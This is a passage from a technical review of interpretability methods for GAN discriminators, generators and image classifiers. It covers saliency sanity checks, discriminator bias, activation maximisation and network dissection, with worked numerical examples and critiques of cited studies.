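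Radford and colleagues also tested the discriminator's features without visualising them. They trained a DCGAN on ImageNet photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, took the feature maps from every convolutional layer of the discriminator, and reduced each map to a 4-by-4 grid. That gave 28,672 numbers per image. A linear classifier on these numbers reached 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which the GAN had never trained on. The best method based on k-means clustering reached 82.0%, and a network trained to recognise distorted copies of individual images reached 84.3%.

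On photographs of house numbers, with only 1,000 labelled examples, the discriminator's features gave an error of 22.5%. A classifier with the same architecture, trained directly on the labelled examples, had a validation error of 28.9%, so the architecture alone doesn't account for the discriminator's lower error.

### Heatmaps from randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, one layer or block at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the heatmaps after each step. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. They repeated the test on smaller networks for MNIST digits and for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The randomised networks can no longer classify anything, so a heatmap that explains a prediction should change.

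A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. If a map looks the same for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels, it can't depend on the relation between images and labels.

Sixt and colleagues later tested more methods, including DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image instead of derivatives, and the version of LRP that passes down only positive contributions. The table also includes guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

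| Method | Effect of random weights on the map | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | changes | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | changes | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | hardly any | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | signs change, outline of the image stays | Adebayo and colleagues |
| LRP, positive contributions only | hardly any, apart from occasional sign flips | Sixt and colleagues |
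| DeepLIFT | changes | Sixt and colleagues |

The two-pixel network helps show why guided backpropagation fails. Replacing the final weights, 2 and −1, with 0.5 and −3 changes the gradient from (1, 3) to (−2.5, 3.5), so increasing the first pixel now lowers the score. Guided backpropagation still discards the negative gradient at $h_2$ and gives (0.5, 0.5), which looks identical to the old (2, 2) after a plotting tool rescales the values. Other random weights would change the guided map of such a small network, but in a network with hundreds of units per layer, the surviving positive gradients seem to reproduce much of the input image whatever the weights are.

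LRP restricted to positive contributions fails for a different reason, which Sixt and colleagues prove. Each layer passes relevance down in fixed positive shares. Suppose one unit passes 70% of its relevance to input A and 30% to input B, while another passes 40% and 60%. After two layers with these shares, the splits are 61 to 39 and 52 to 48. After four, both are about 57 to 43. Where the relevance started then makes almost no difference, so the last layer's weights affect little except the map's overall size. On one photograph of a cat and a dog, this method produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

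A discriminator is especially vulnerable to this failure because its final weights determine which features count towards "real". A map that barely depends on those weights can show where the features respond but can't explain the score. Comparing maps for the two labels doesn't help either, because a discriminator has only one logit, so the map for "generated" is just the map for "real" with the signs reversed.

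Failing methods can still give convincing pictures because their heatmaps can highlight edges. Adebayo and colleagues examined a network that applies a single 3-by-3 filter across an image and adds up the responses. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding positions are active. In a smooth area, the nine are usually all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. At an edge the pattern changes, which makes the edge visible in the heatmap. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced maps strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. In a portrait, edges fall on the eyes, lips and hairline, where people expect a face network's evidence to be.

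The first of several replies to the tests, Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018), addressed an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It traced the workshop paper's result for integrated gradients to comparing absolute values and including the digits' black background. With the signs kept, the correlation between the original map and the map from the randomised network fell to zero. With absolute values and no background, it levelled off at about 0.4. Two sets of random numbers, each multiplied by the same digit, correlate about as strongly, so the remaining resemblance comes from the picture itself. An unsigned integrated-gradients map of a portrait may therefore contain a recognisable face even if the network is untrained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later reported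 results with and without signs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made a broader objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The similarity measure in these tests depends on how the two maps vary together, and pure noise doesn't vary with anything, so a meaningless noisy map gets an excellent result. They ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the 30 regions that a heatmap marked as most important and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

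They also argued that a good map should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the score, whatever the weights above those layers. Skip connections copy values past a layer, so randomising that layer may hardly change the output. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a pass-or-fail check, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. That seems right. Guided backpropagation finds regions that matter to a classifier, yet it barely reflects the layers that turn those regions into a particular label. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers one way to reconcile these two findings, by proposing that the maps represent the input information the network uses rather than a score for each pixel.

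The blurring test is harder to apply to a discriminator. Blur removes detail from a dog without adding evidence for any other label, but it may itself be a sign of a generated image. Blurring a region could therefore lower the real-or-fake score even if that region had no effect on the original score. The randomisation test is easier to adapt. It keeps the photograph and the lower layers fixed, randomises the final weights, and checks whether the signed map changes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the original test on a new kind of image classifier and found that the maps changed substantially, but it tested maps for labels, not for real-or-fake scores.

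### Scores from a StyleGAN3 face discriminator

Researchers can also study a score without heatmaps, by scoring many photographs and comparing the highest and lowest. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*. They used Nvidia's StyleGAN3 discriminator to score every photograph in FFHQ, the dataset it had trained on. These photographs are all real, so a measure of realism would have little reason to vary with the lighting or the person.

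The scores rose steadily with luminance, a weighted average of the three colours that approximates how bright an image looks. They also rose with lighter skin and with redness, and pink hair appeared in many of the 100 highest-scoring images. In a separate test, 300 people rated the perceived race of faces sampled from the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring images. They rated 74% of the high-scoring faces as white and none as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the low-scoring images.

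A second study used 1,043 faces from Google Image Search, with crowdsourced labels for race, skin tone and hair length. White men with short hair scored highest. Long hair was associated with lower scores for men, especially Black men, but made little difference for white and Asian women. In a regression on the raters' answers, long hair and dark skin had the most negative weights. In a separate analysis, decision trees still used race ratings and skin tone after splitting on average colour, so colour alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

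These are correlations in a single trained network. The team cropped the search results to the face, whereas FFHQ pictures include hair and background, so some of the scored images may be unlike any in the training data. Search results for different groups may also differ in lighting or photographic style. Changing the brightness of one photograph without changing the person would separate some of these causes.

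In theory, the discriminator's score compares how often an image's features appear in photographs and in generated faces. Suppose pink hair appears in 0.5% of the photographs and 0.1% of the generated faces. If nothing else distinguishes the two sets, the ideal score for a photograph with pink hair is $0.5/(0.5+0.1)\approx0.83$. A rare feature should therefore score highly if the generator produces it even more rarely. Grissom and colleagues instead interpret the score as a measure of what the discriminator counts as a human face, and they treat the rarity of pink hair in FFHQ as a sign that the high scores are pathological. Counting pink hair in the generator's output would show whether it is even rarer there.

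The same reasoning makes the result for skin tone harder to justify. Dark-skinned faces would deserve low scores only if the generator drew them more often than they appear in FFHQ. That seems unlikely, since the paper cites earlier work in which StyleGAN's most common output was a white woman. More likely, the discriminator gives real photographs of Black people low scores because it is far from ideal. Anyone who used such scores to filter out "unrealistic" pictures would remove many of these photographs.

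A heatmap could easily miss this dependence on brightness. Suppose the logit rises by 2 as the average brightness of a 1024-by-1024 image goes from 0 to 1. Each pixel then has a derivative of about 0.000002. If ten pixels along an eyelid have derivatives of 0.01, they will be about 5,000 times brighter than the others in the heatmap, and everything else will look black. Yet brightening the whole image by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, while brightening only the ten eyelid pixels by the same amount raises it by 0.01.

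### Heatmaps for a generator

Since a generator outputs a whole image, the researcher must first choose a score to explain. A property such as "smiling" needs a second network, usually a classifier trained on CelebA's attribute tags. If $C$ is that classifier's logit for the generated image $x=G(z)$, the gradient with respect to one cell of a feature map inside the generator is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial h_k(u,v)}=\sum_j\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial h_k(u,v)}$$

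where $j$ runs over the pixels. Unlike the latent code, the cell has a position, so these values do form a picture. But every term multiplies a derivative from the classifier by one from the generator.

Suppose raising a cell's value by 1 raises a mouth pixel by 0.5 and a background pixel by 2. If the smile classifier's derivatives are 0.4 for the mouth pixel and 0.1 for the background pixel, each pixel contributes 0.2, and the cell's credit is 0.4. With a second classifier that has the same derivative for the mouth and none for the background, the credit would be only 0.2, even though the generator is the same. A bright cell may therefore reflect a smile classifier that relies on irrelevant background, and a reader can't tell this from the map alone. Repeating the calculation with a separately trained classifier would help, as would randomising the generator and the classifier one at a time.

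*xAI-GAN* (2020), by Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, uses the discriminator as the second network and feeds its heatmaps back into training. In an ordinary GAN, the generator's update begins with $\Delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the generated image. xAI-GAN also computes a heatmap $M$ of the discriminator's decision, takes absolute values, and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. The update then uses

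$$\Delta'=\Delta+\alpha\,\Delta\odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and $\alpha$ is a small constant. Pixels that the heatmap marks as important get a larger correction. The heatmaps came from gradient saliency or from two methods that also work on ordinary classifiers: LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the image, and DeepSHAP, which compares the image with reference images. The team switched the heatmaps on halfway through training, when the discriminator had learned enough to make them more useful.

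They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features on real and generated images; lower is better. On MNIST, the standard GAN scored 1.31 and the heatmap versions 1.21 to 1.36. With 35% of the training images, the standard GAN scored 1.75 and the heatmap versions 1.41 to 1.55. The results on Fashion MNIST were similar. On CIFAR-10, the heatmap versions trained on only a fifth of the images and scored 210 to 218, compared with 215 for a standard GAN trained on all of them. These CIFAR-10 scores are all very poor, so the differences between them mean little. None of the datasets contains face portraits.

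Better images don't show that the heatmaps were faithful. For a greyscale image, the saliency version of $M$ is the absolute value of $\Delta$, rescaled. If two pixels have gradients of 0.4 and −0.1, then $M$ is 1 and 0.25, and with $\alpha=0.2$ the new gradients are 0.48 and −0.105. The update exaggerates differences already in the gradient and adds no information about the discriminator. Nagisetty and colleagues compared their method with standard GANs and with a data augmentation technique. A random mask with the same average value would be a better control, since any positive mask increases the size of the updates.

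### Detectors trained on a fixed set of fakes

Classifier heatmaps are better suited to a detector trained on faces from finished generators than to a GAN discriminator. In *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (2023), Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues started from EfficientNet-B1, an ImageNet classifier, and trained new final layers on 30,000 LinkedIn profile photographs and 30,000 faces generated by three versions of StyleGAN and three diffusion models. Unlike the fakes shown to a discriminator, these didn't change during training, so "generated" meant the same thing throughout.

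The detector caught 98% of new fakes from the generators it was trained on and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real photographs. It caught 84.5% of fakes from other generators overall, but only 19.4% of faces from Midjourney. The team applied integrated gradients without altering the network and averaged the maps over 100 aligned StyleGAN2 faces. The averaged map was brightest over the face and other areas of skin. They took this as further evidence that the detector had learned something about the structure of generated faces rather than a low-level trace left by the generator.

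The averaged map is weak evidence for that. It is unsigned, and the paper shows no map from a randomised network for comparison. If the baseline was black, integrated gradients multiplied each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness. The average of 100 unsigned maps would then look like a face even with random gradients, because it would resemble the average brightness of 100 aligned faces.

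Other experiments in the paper support the claim better because they changed the images. Turning the faces upside down reduced the detection rate from 98.0% to 77.7%, while mirroring them left to right had no effect. A detector that relied only on fine noise would probably be less sensitive to turning a face upside down.

Aniano Porcile and colleagues also found that the detector classified every generated picture without a face as real, even when it came from a generator in the training set. Every fake in the training data contained a face, but some of the real profile photographs did not, so the detector had probably learned to treat a missing face as a sign of a real photograph. A heatmap that is bright over the face is equally consistent with a detector that checks whether a face is present and one that finds flaws in the skin or the eyes.

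## Images synthesised to excite a unit

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, uses an optimiser to search for an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. It is one way to investigate what about a face excites the network, which a heatmap that is bright over the face doesn't reveal.

### Gradient ascent on pixels

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal and the update rule, here in this report's notation:

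$$x^*=\arg\max_x h_k(x),\qquad x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the response of unit $k$ to image $x$, usually averaged over its feature map, and $\eta$ is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the pixels change.

For example, the unit $h=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, responds to a bright pixel beside a dark one. From the image (0.6, 0.5), the response is 0.1 and the gradient is (1, −1). With a step size of $\eta=0.1$, the first step of gradient ascent gives (0.7, 0.4) and a response of 0.3. After five steps, the image is (1, 0), a sharp edge, and the response has reached its maximum of 1. From (0.5, 0.6), however, the unit is inactive and its gradient is zero, so the image never changes. In a real network, gradient ascent can also stop at a local maximum, so different starting images may give different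 results.

The same procedure works for a single cell of a feature map, a whole layer or a label's score. For labels, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) favours the logit over the softmax probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other labels less likely.

Gradient ascent on its own mostly produces noise. Olah and colleagues describe images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit but never occur in photographs. They don't fully understand the cause, but they think pooling and convolutions that skip positions play an important part.

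Moving a unit across an image more than one pixel at a time can add stripes to the synthesised image, even if the unit doesn't respond specifically to stripes. Suppose a unit adds up three neighbouring pixels in a row and the network moves it two pixels at a time. Away from the ends of the row, every second pixel falls inside two windows and the rest fall inside one. The gradient of the total output is therefore 2, 1, 2, 1, and every step adds stripes one pixel wide.

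Jitter, which shifts the image by a random amount before each step, removes this pattern. Each pixel then gets a gradient of 2 on about half the steps and 1 on the rest, so the stripes average out. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%.

Another remedy is to penalise fine detail directly. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 have a penalty of 3 and the single edge 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The penalty also discourages detail that the unit may respond to, such as eyelashes or skin texture.

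Olah and colleagues argue for synthesising images, even when a dataset already contains photographs that excite the unit, because optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside it. But a single synthesised image can mislead too. In one of their examples, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. When they synthesised several images and optimised them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. The photographs that excited it included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

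### DeepDream on face discriminators

DeepDream, which Google engineers published in 2015, usually starts from a photograph and excites a whole layer at once. A common version maximises the sum of the layer's squared values. The derivative of $h^2$ is $2h$ times the derivative of $h$, so a cell with value 3 influences the next step six times as much as a cell with value 0.5. The procedure amplifies whatever the layer already responds to in the photograph, so a cloud that looks slightly like a dog gradually turns into one.

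*Discriminator Synthesis* (Porres, 2021) applied DeepDream to the discriminators of StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. The models included three trained on FFHQ at different resolutions and one trained on MetFaces, a set of faces from artworks. Others were trained on images of cars, cats, horses, churches and video game footage.

A StyleGAN2 discriminator processes an image in blocks, each halving the resolution, from 1024 by 1024 down to 4 by 4 in the largest models. The early, high-resolution blocks generally gave nothing meaningful. Porres displayed results from the 256-by-256 block downwards, and found that the fully connected layers at the end added little of interest beyond the last convolutional layer.

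The pictures also depended on how DeepDream resized the image before passing it to the network. DeepDream processes several shrunken copies of the image, called octaves, to add both large and small patterns. A discriminator takes input of a fixed size, so small copies can cause errors in its later layers. Enlarging each copy back to full size fixes this but roughly doubles the running time. Without the enlargement, the pictures were blurrier and sometimes vastly different, even with the same network, layer and starting photograph. Anyone using such a picture to describe a layer would have to choose between the two versions.

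Porres found possible traces of FFHQ in two models that started from a network trained on FFHQ and were then trained on other images, one on satellite photographs and the other on the work of the artist Frea Buckler. Their high-resolution blocks gave quite similar pictures. Porres suggests that the later training was short and changed mainly the low-resolution blocks, leaving the high-resolution ones much as they were. That is plausible, but the comparison lacks a model trained on satellite images from scratch, and every picture in it began from the same FFHQ portrait. Comparing the two models' weights with those of the original network would test the explanation without relying on pictures.

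Porres describes the work as purely artistic and includes no quantitative test. The work shows that DeepDream runs on a face discriminator and that some layers produce striking images. It doesn't show whether the patterns in those images describe what the layers respond to in ordinary photographs. Maximising the real-or-fake score would be no more reliable, because the search can produce images that aren't plausible faces, and the theory of the ideal discriminator puts no limit on the score for such images.

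### A generator as the prior

Jitter and smoothness penalties rely on simple rules about what images look like. A learned prior replaces these rules with a network that has trained on real images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ for this purpose, and searched over its input code $y$ instead of the pixels:

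$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\big(h_k(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert\big)$$

The penalty, with $\lambda=0.005$, keeps the code small. The generator could reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the hidden features of a classifier, CaffeNet. It was trained with a discriminator, as in a GAN, but also to match the original photograph and its features.

The chain rule gives the gradient for the code as the transpose of the generator's Jacobian multiplied by the pixel gradient. Suppose a generator takes a code of two numbers and outputs four pixels in a row, with the first number setting the left pair and the second the right pair. A pixel gradient of (1, −1, 1, −1) would add noise in the form of fine stripes, but it becomes (0, 0) for the code because the generator can't produce them. A pixel gradient of (1, 1, −1, −1) becomes (2, −2), so the search can still brighten the left half and darken the right.

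The resulting images looked far more natural than earlier ones. But the method fails when a unit really does respond to fine stripes. The code gradient is still zero, so the search returns its starting image, which has nothing to do with the unit.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of the synthesised image came from the prior. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary labels and 1,000 more whose photographs they had altered. For one classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. With the original generator, images for the altered labels came out jumbled, miscoloured or blurred, while images for the ordinary labels often looked normal. So this prior could produce unnatural images when the classifier responded to them.

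The images still showed signs of the generator's influence. They got worse as the classifier's architecture became less like CaffeNet's, and the faces of people and animals came out poorly. The team also chose the optimisation settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognisable the image was.

### Photorealistic faces from a CelebA classifier

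A StyleGAN2 generator solves the problem of poor faces, perhaps too well. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, used one to examine a classifier that they had first trained on ImageNet and then on CelebA's attribute tags. They searched over $w$, the code after StyleGAN2's first network has transformed it:

$$w^*=\arg\max_w\; F_k(\text{downscale}(G(w)))-\lambda\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2$$

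$F_k$ is the average response of unit $k$ in the classifier. Every search began at $\hat w$, the centre of the space of transformed codes, which produces a typical face. With a small $\lambda$, the results resembled caricatures.

Suppose a unit responds only to a patch of blue. A face generator will produce a portrait with a blue background or a blue shirt. The viewer will probably look at the face, even though the unit would respond just as well to a blue wall. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that learned priors in general make it difficult to separate what the generator contributes from what the network under study contributes. This is most difficult when the prior can produce only one kind of object, as a face generator does.

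For the top convolutional layer, Szabó and colleagues also ran the search without a generator. The results were rougher, but often had the same distinctive facial features as the photorealistic versions, which is good evidence that the generator did not introduce those features. The comparison also revealed some false features. For example, the person's apparent gender could be an artefact of the optimisation even when it stayed the same over many runs with StyleGAN2. Repeating the search was a weak check because every run started from the same average face and differed only in the generator's random noise.

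The second comparison reversed the signs of one unit's largest weights, up to 39 of them. Most of these changes hardly affected the picture, but a few changed it a lot. Eventually the optimiser could not move away from $\hat w$. The output was then a good portrait of a typical face, and only comparison with the other pictures in the series showed that the search had failed.

Both comparisons were qualitative, as the team acknowledges. Several controls could turn the objection into a measurement:

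| Control | Result if the prior supplied the feature |
|---|---|
| Randomise the unit's weights and search again | the same feature appears |
| Start from many different faces | the feature varies with the starting face |
| Search without the generator | the feature is missing |
| Edit the feature out of the synthesised face | the unit's response barely falls |

The size of the response matters too. If a unit's response is 2.0 for the average face, 2.3 for the synthesised face and 9 for some photographs, the search has not found an image that strongly excites the unit, however convincing the synthesised face looks.

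This study used a GAN to examine a classifier. Using the same method on the GAN's own discriminator would add a complication, because the search could only find images that the generator can produce. A discriminator may well have units for details of real photographs that its generator gets wrong, such as the fine structure of hair, and the search would probably miss those units.

Some critics of machine vision use the term "perceptual bias" for the difference between how people expect a network to represent images and how it does. They argue that jitter, smoothness penalties and generators make the picture legible by removing what is foreign about the network's processing, so the most legible picture is the least representative. This trade-off is real, but the noisy image produced without these methods isn't necessarily the most faithful. It shows how the network responds to noise, while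 a researcher who studies faces usually wants to know how it responds to photographs.

### Can people predict a unit from its picture?

One way to test a synthesised image is to ask whether it helps people predict what the unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that excited a unit of an ImageNet classifier strongly or weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs excited it more. With synthesised images, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs from the dataset, they were right 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident. The samples were small, with 10 people in the main experiment and 23 in the second, which replicated the result.

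That task favours photographs if the test images also show a unit's cause together with its usual surroundings. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested the claim about causes directly. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and asked people which version excited the unit more. People who had seen no example images were right 60% of the time, and those who had seen synthesised images about 67%. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of synthesised images and photographs gave 66% to 67%. Synthesised images therefore helped a little, but no more than the photographs they were meant to improve on.

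The result extends beyond one old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 answers about nine models. They made no synthesised images for the two vision transformers, which are not built from convolutional layers, because there was no generally accepted method. For the other seven models, photographs were more helpful than synthesised images. Accuracy also fell sharply when the test photographs produced less extreme responses in the unit. A person may therefore recognise an image that strongly excites a unit without knowing how the unit responds to most other images.

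None of these experiments used a network trained only on faces, where the comparison could give a different result. Whatever a unit in such a network responds to, the nine aligned portraits that excite it most all have eyes, a nose and a mouth. Photographs would therefore be less informative than they are on ImageNet, where the examples for a fur unit might show objects as different as a dog and a spoon. It is unclear whether synthesised faces would be more informative, since a face prior adds the same irrelevant features.

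### Different paths through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a classifier processes synthesised images in the same way as photographs. They made images for the labels of Inception-V1, recorded the values in every layer, and measured how closely these correlated with the values for photographs with the same label. They rescaled the result so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs with the same label, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs with different labels. For example, if the correlation is 0.6 between two photographs of cats, 0.2 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.3 between a photograph of a cat and a synthesised cat, the rescaled figure is $(0.3-0.2)/(0.6-0.2)=0.25$.

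The figure was close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers, so in those layers a synthesised cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be acceptable, because a visualisation can have unusual colours and textures, but the similarity was still low in layers thought to respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks that classified photographs almost normally but whose visualisations showed whatever picture the team had chosen.

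Repeating the test on a face discriminator would require different reference points, because its training images all show the same kind of object. Smiling and unsmiling faces could replace the cats and aeroplanes. However, aligned faces may have such similar values, whatever their expressions, that the reference points for 0 and 1 would be very close together, and small errors would then change the result a lot.

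The paper's theoretical argument is that one can infer little about a function from its highest and lowest points. Suppose two units respond to the brightness of a picture, and both give 0 for black and 1 for white. The first unit's response rises steeply to 0.9 by brightness 0.1, then slowly to 1. The second's rises slowly to 0.1 by brightness 0.9, then steeply to 1. At brightness 0.5 their responses are about 0.94 and 0.06, yet activation maximisation returns a white picture for both. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing only the two extreme images and their values can't guarantee a better prediction of a unit's response to another image than guessing the midpoint of those values.

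This result concerns the worst case. Visualisations of ordinary trained networks still carry some information, as the 82% in Borowski's experiment shows. But the result means that the evidence has to come from testing the particular network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image to photographs that excite a unit, instead of maximising the unit. It optimises the image until the values in several earlier layers have a similar distribution to those for the photographs. To compute the loss, it sorts both sets of values and averages the squared differences. If a feature map holds 4, 5 and 6 for the synthesised image but 0, 1 and 5 for the photographs, the loss is $(16+16+1)/3=11$. A repeated pattern that is strong everywhere gets a high loss unless the photographs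 contain it too.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those of the earlier MACO method. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, identified the intended label for 66.6% of VITAL's images from one classifier, against 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also scored higher and were described more accurately. However, these tests mostly measure how recognisable the images are. Participants judged how well a hidden unit's image resembled the photographs that excite the unit, which favours VITAL because it fits its images to such photographs. VITAL does not directly address the objections in *Don't trust your eyes*, though its objective should make the network process a synthesised image more like a photograph.

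Faces would be a hard test for this method because sorting the values discards their positions. In an early layer, a face with its eyes below its mouth could match a normal face perfectly. The problem is smaller in later layers, whose units cover larger areas, but Görgün and colleagues report that all the methods they tried had difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. They weight the values by layer-wise relevance propagation to remove features that merely accompany the relevant one, so any faults in the relevance scores carry over into the image.

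*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives a newer example of the original problem. It describes images, made by sparse edits to a white canvas, whose feature vectors closely resembled those of a target photograph, although people could see no resemblance. Gradually blending such an image into a real target image often made the similarity drop sharply before recovering. If the synthetic image had been a faint version of the target, the similarity should have risen steadily.

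### Why a generator rarely needs the method

A researcher can search for the latent code that most excites a unit in a generator, then look at the face that the code produces. The face is likely to be realistic if a penalty keeps the code close to the ones used in training. But the researcher can usually get the same information more simply by generating 10,000 faces from random codes and sorting them by the unit's response.

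Neither approach isolates what a unit contributes to the picture, because both show whatever accompanies a strong response. For a unit that produces teeth, the code that excites it most may produce a laughing person with raised cheeks and creases around the eyes, since changing the code also changes the activation of every other unit. If the researcher keeps the code fixed and raises only the teeth unit's activation, the picture shows that unit's own effect, and the cheeks and eyes stay as they were.

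That experiment takes one pass through the later layers instead of hundreds of optimisation steps, and it needs no jitter or learned prior because the generator already turns its hidden values into an image. Researchers can also paint with a generator by switching units on at chosen positions. The values must stay within their normal range, however. A unit whose value usually lies between 0 and 5 may produce a smear when set to 50, which would be as poor a guide to the unit's ordinary role as the noise from unconstrained gradient ascent.

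## Matching single units to visible parts of an image

To raise the activation of a teeth unit, researchers first have to find it among the hundreds of units in a layer. Dissection finds it by comparing each unit's feature map with the regions that a visible concept, such as teeth, covers in many images. The method was first used on classifiers, whose feature maps line up with the input image. A generator's feature maps line up with the output image, so the same comparison works if there is a way to mark which output pixels show teeth.

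### Network Dissection in a classifier

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five labelled datasets into one called Broden. It covers colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and most of its images have labels for every pixel.

The team passed the images through a trained classifier and recorded every unit's feature maps. For each unit $k$, they found the value $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then enlarged each feature map to the size of the image and marked the area above $T_k$. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked area in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$, the intersection over union (IoU) is

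$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit's mask covers 20 pixels, a lamp covers 30, and 15 pixels belong to both. The union is 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 pixels, so the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the mask and 8% of the concept overlap when their areas are equal.

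Raters mostly agreed with the automatic labels in late layers. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier trained on photographs of places, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. Both comparisons exclude units that the raters could not interpret.

IoU is a reasonable choice of score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of the unit's active images that contain the concept is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", and the share of the concept's images that activate the unit is 1 for both "pet" and "dog", so neither measure singles out "pet". IoU gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". The paper also tested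 18 metrics by deleting correct labels or adding wrong ones, and IoU was one of only five whose scores responded properly. It describes passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. They rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which mixes its 256 units into 256 new ones. For example, if one unit responds to eyes and another to mouths, a 45-degree rotation gives two units that each respond to a mixture of both. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the network would classify images as before, but the number of different concepts detected by single units fell by 80%. The trained units were therefore much easier to label than arbitrary mixtures of them, though some concepts may still correspond to a combination of many units.

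### Dissecting a generator

A generator's images come without labels. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues generated images from random codes and used a segmentation network, trained on labelled photographs of scenes, to assign a concept to each pixel. The network recognised 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves to find units that specialise in one part of it.

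They kept the IoU score but replaced the fixed 0.5% threshold with one chosen for each pair of unit and concept:

$$t_{u,c}=\arg\max_t \frac{I(\text{mask above } t;\ \text{concept})}{H(\text{mask above } t,\ \text{concept})}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one mask reduces uncertainty about the other, and $H$ is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty of the two masks together. If a table covers half of all pixels, a mask that matches it exactly has $I=H=1$ bit and a ratio of 1, while an unrelated mask of the same size has $I=0$, $H=2$ bits and a ratio of 0.

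The flexible threshold matters for portraits because it lets the mask grow to the size of the concept. A mask limited to 0.5% of positions can't have an IoU above 0.005/0.4 = 0.0125 with a concept that fills 40% of the pixels, even if the mask lies entirely inside it. Under that limit, no unit could count as a detector for skin or background in a tightly cropped face.

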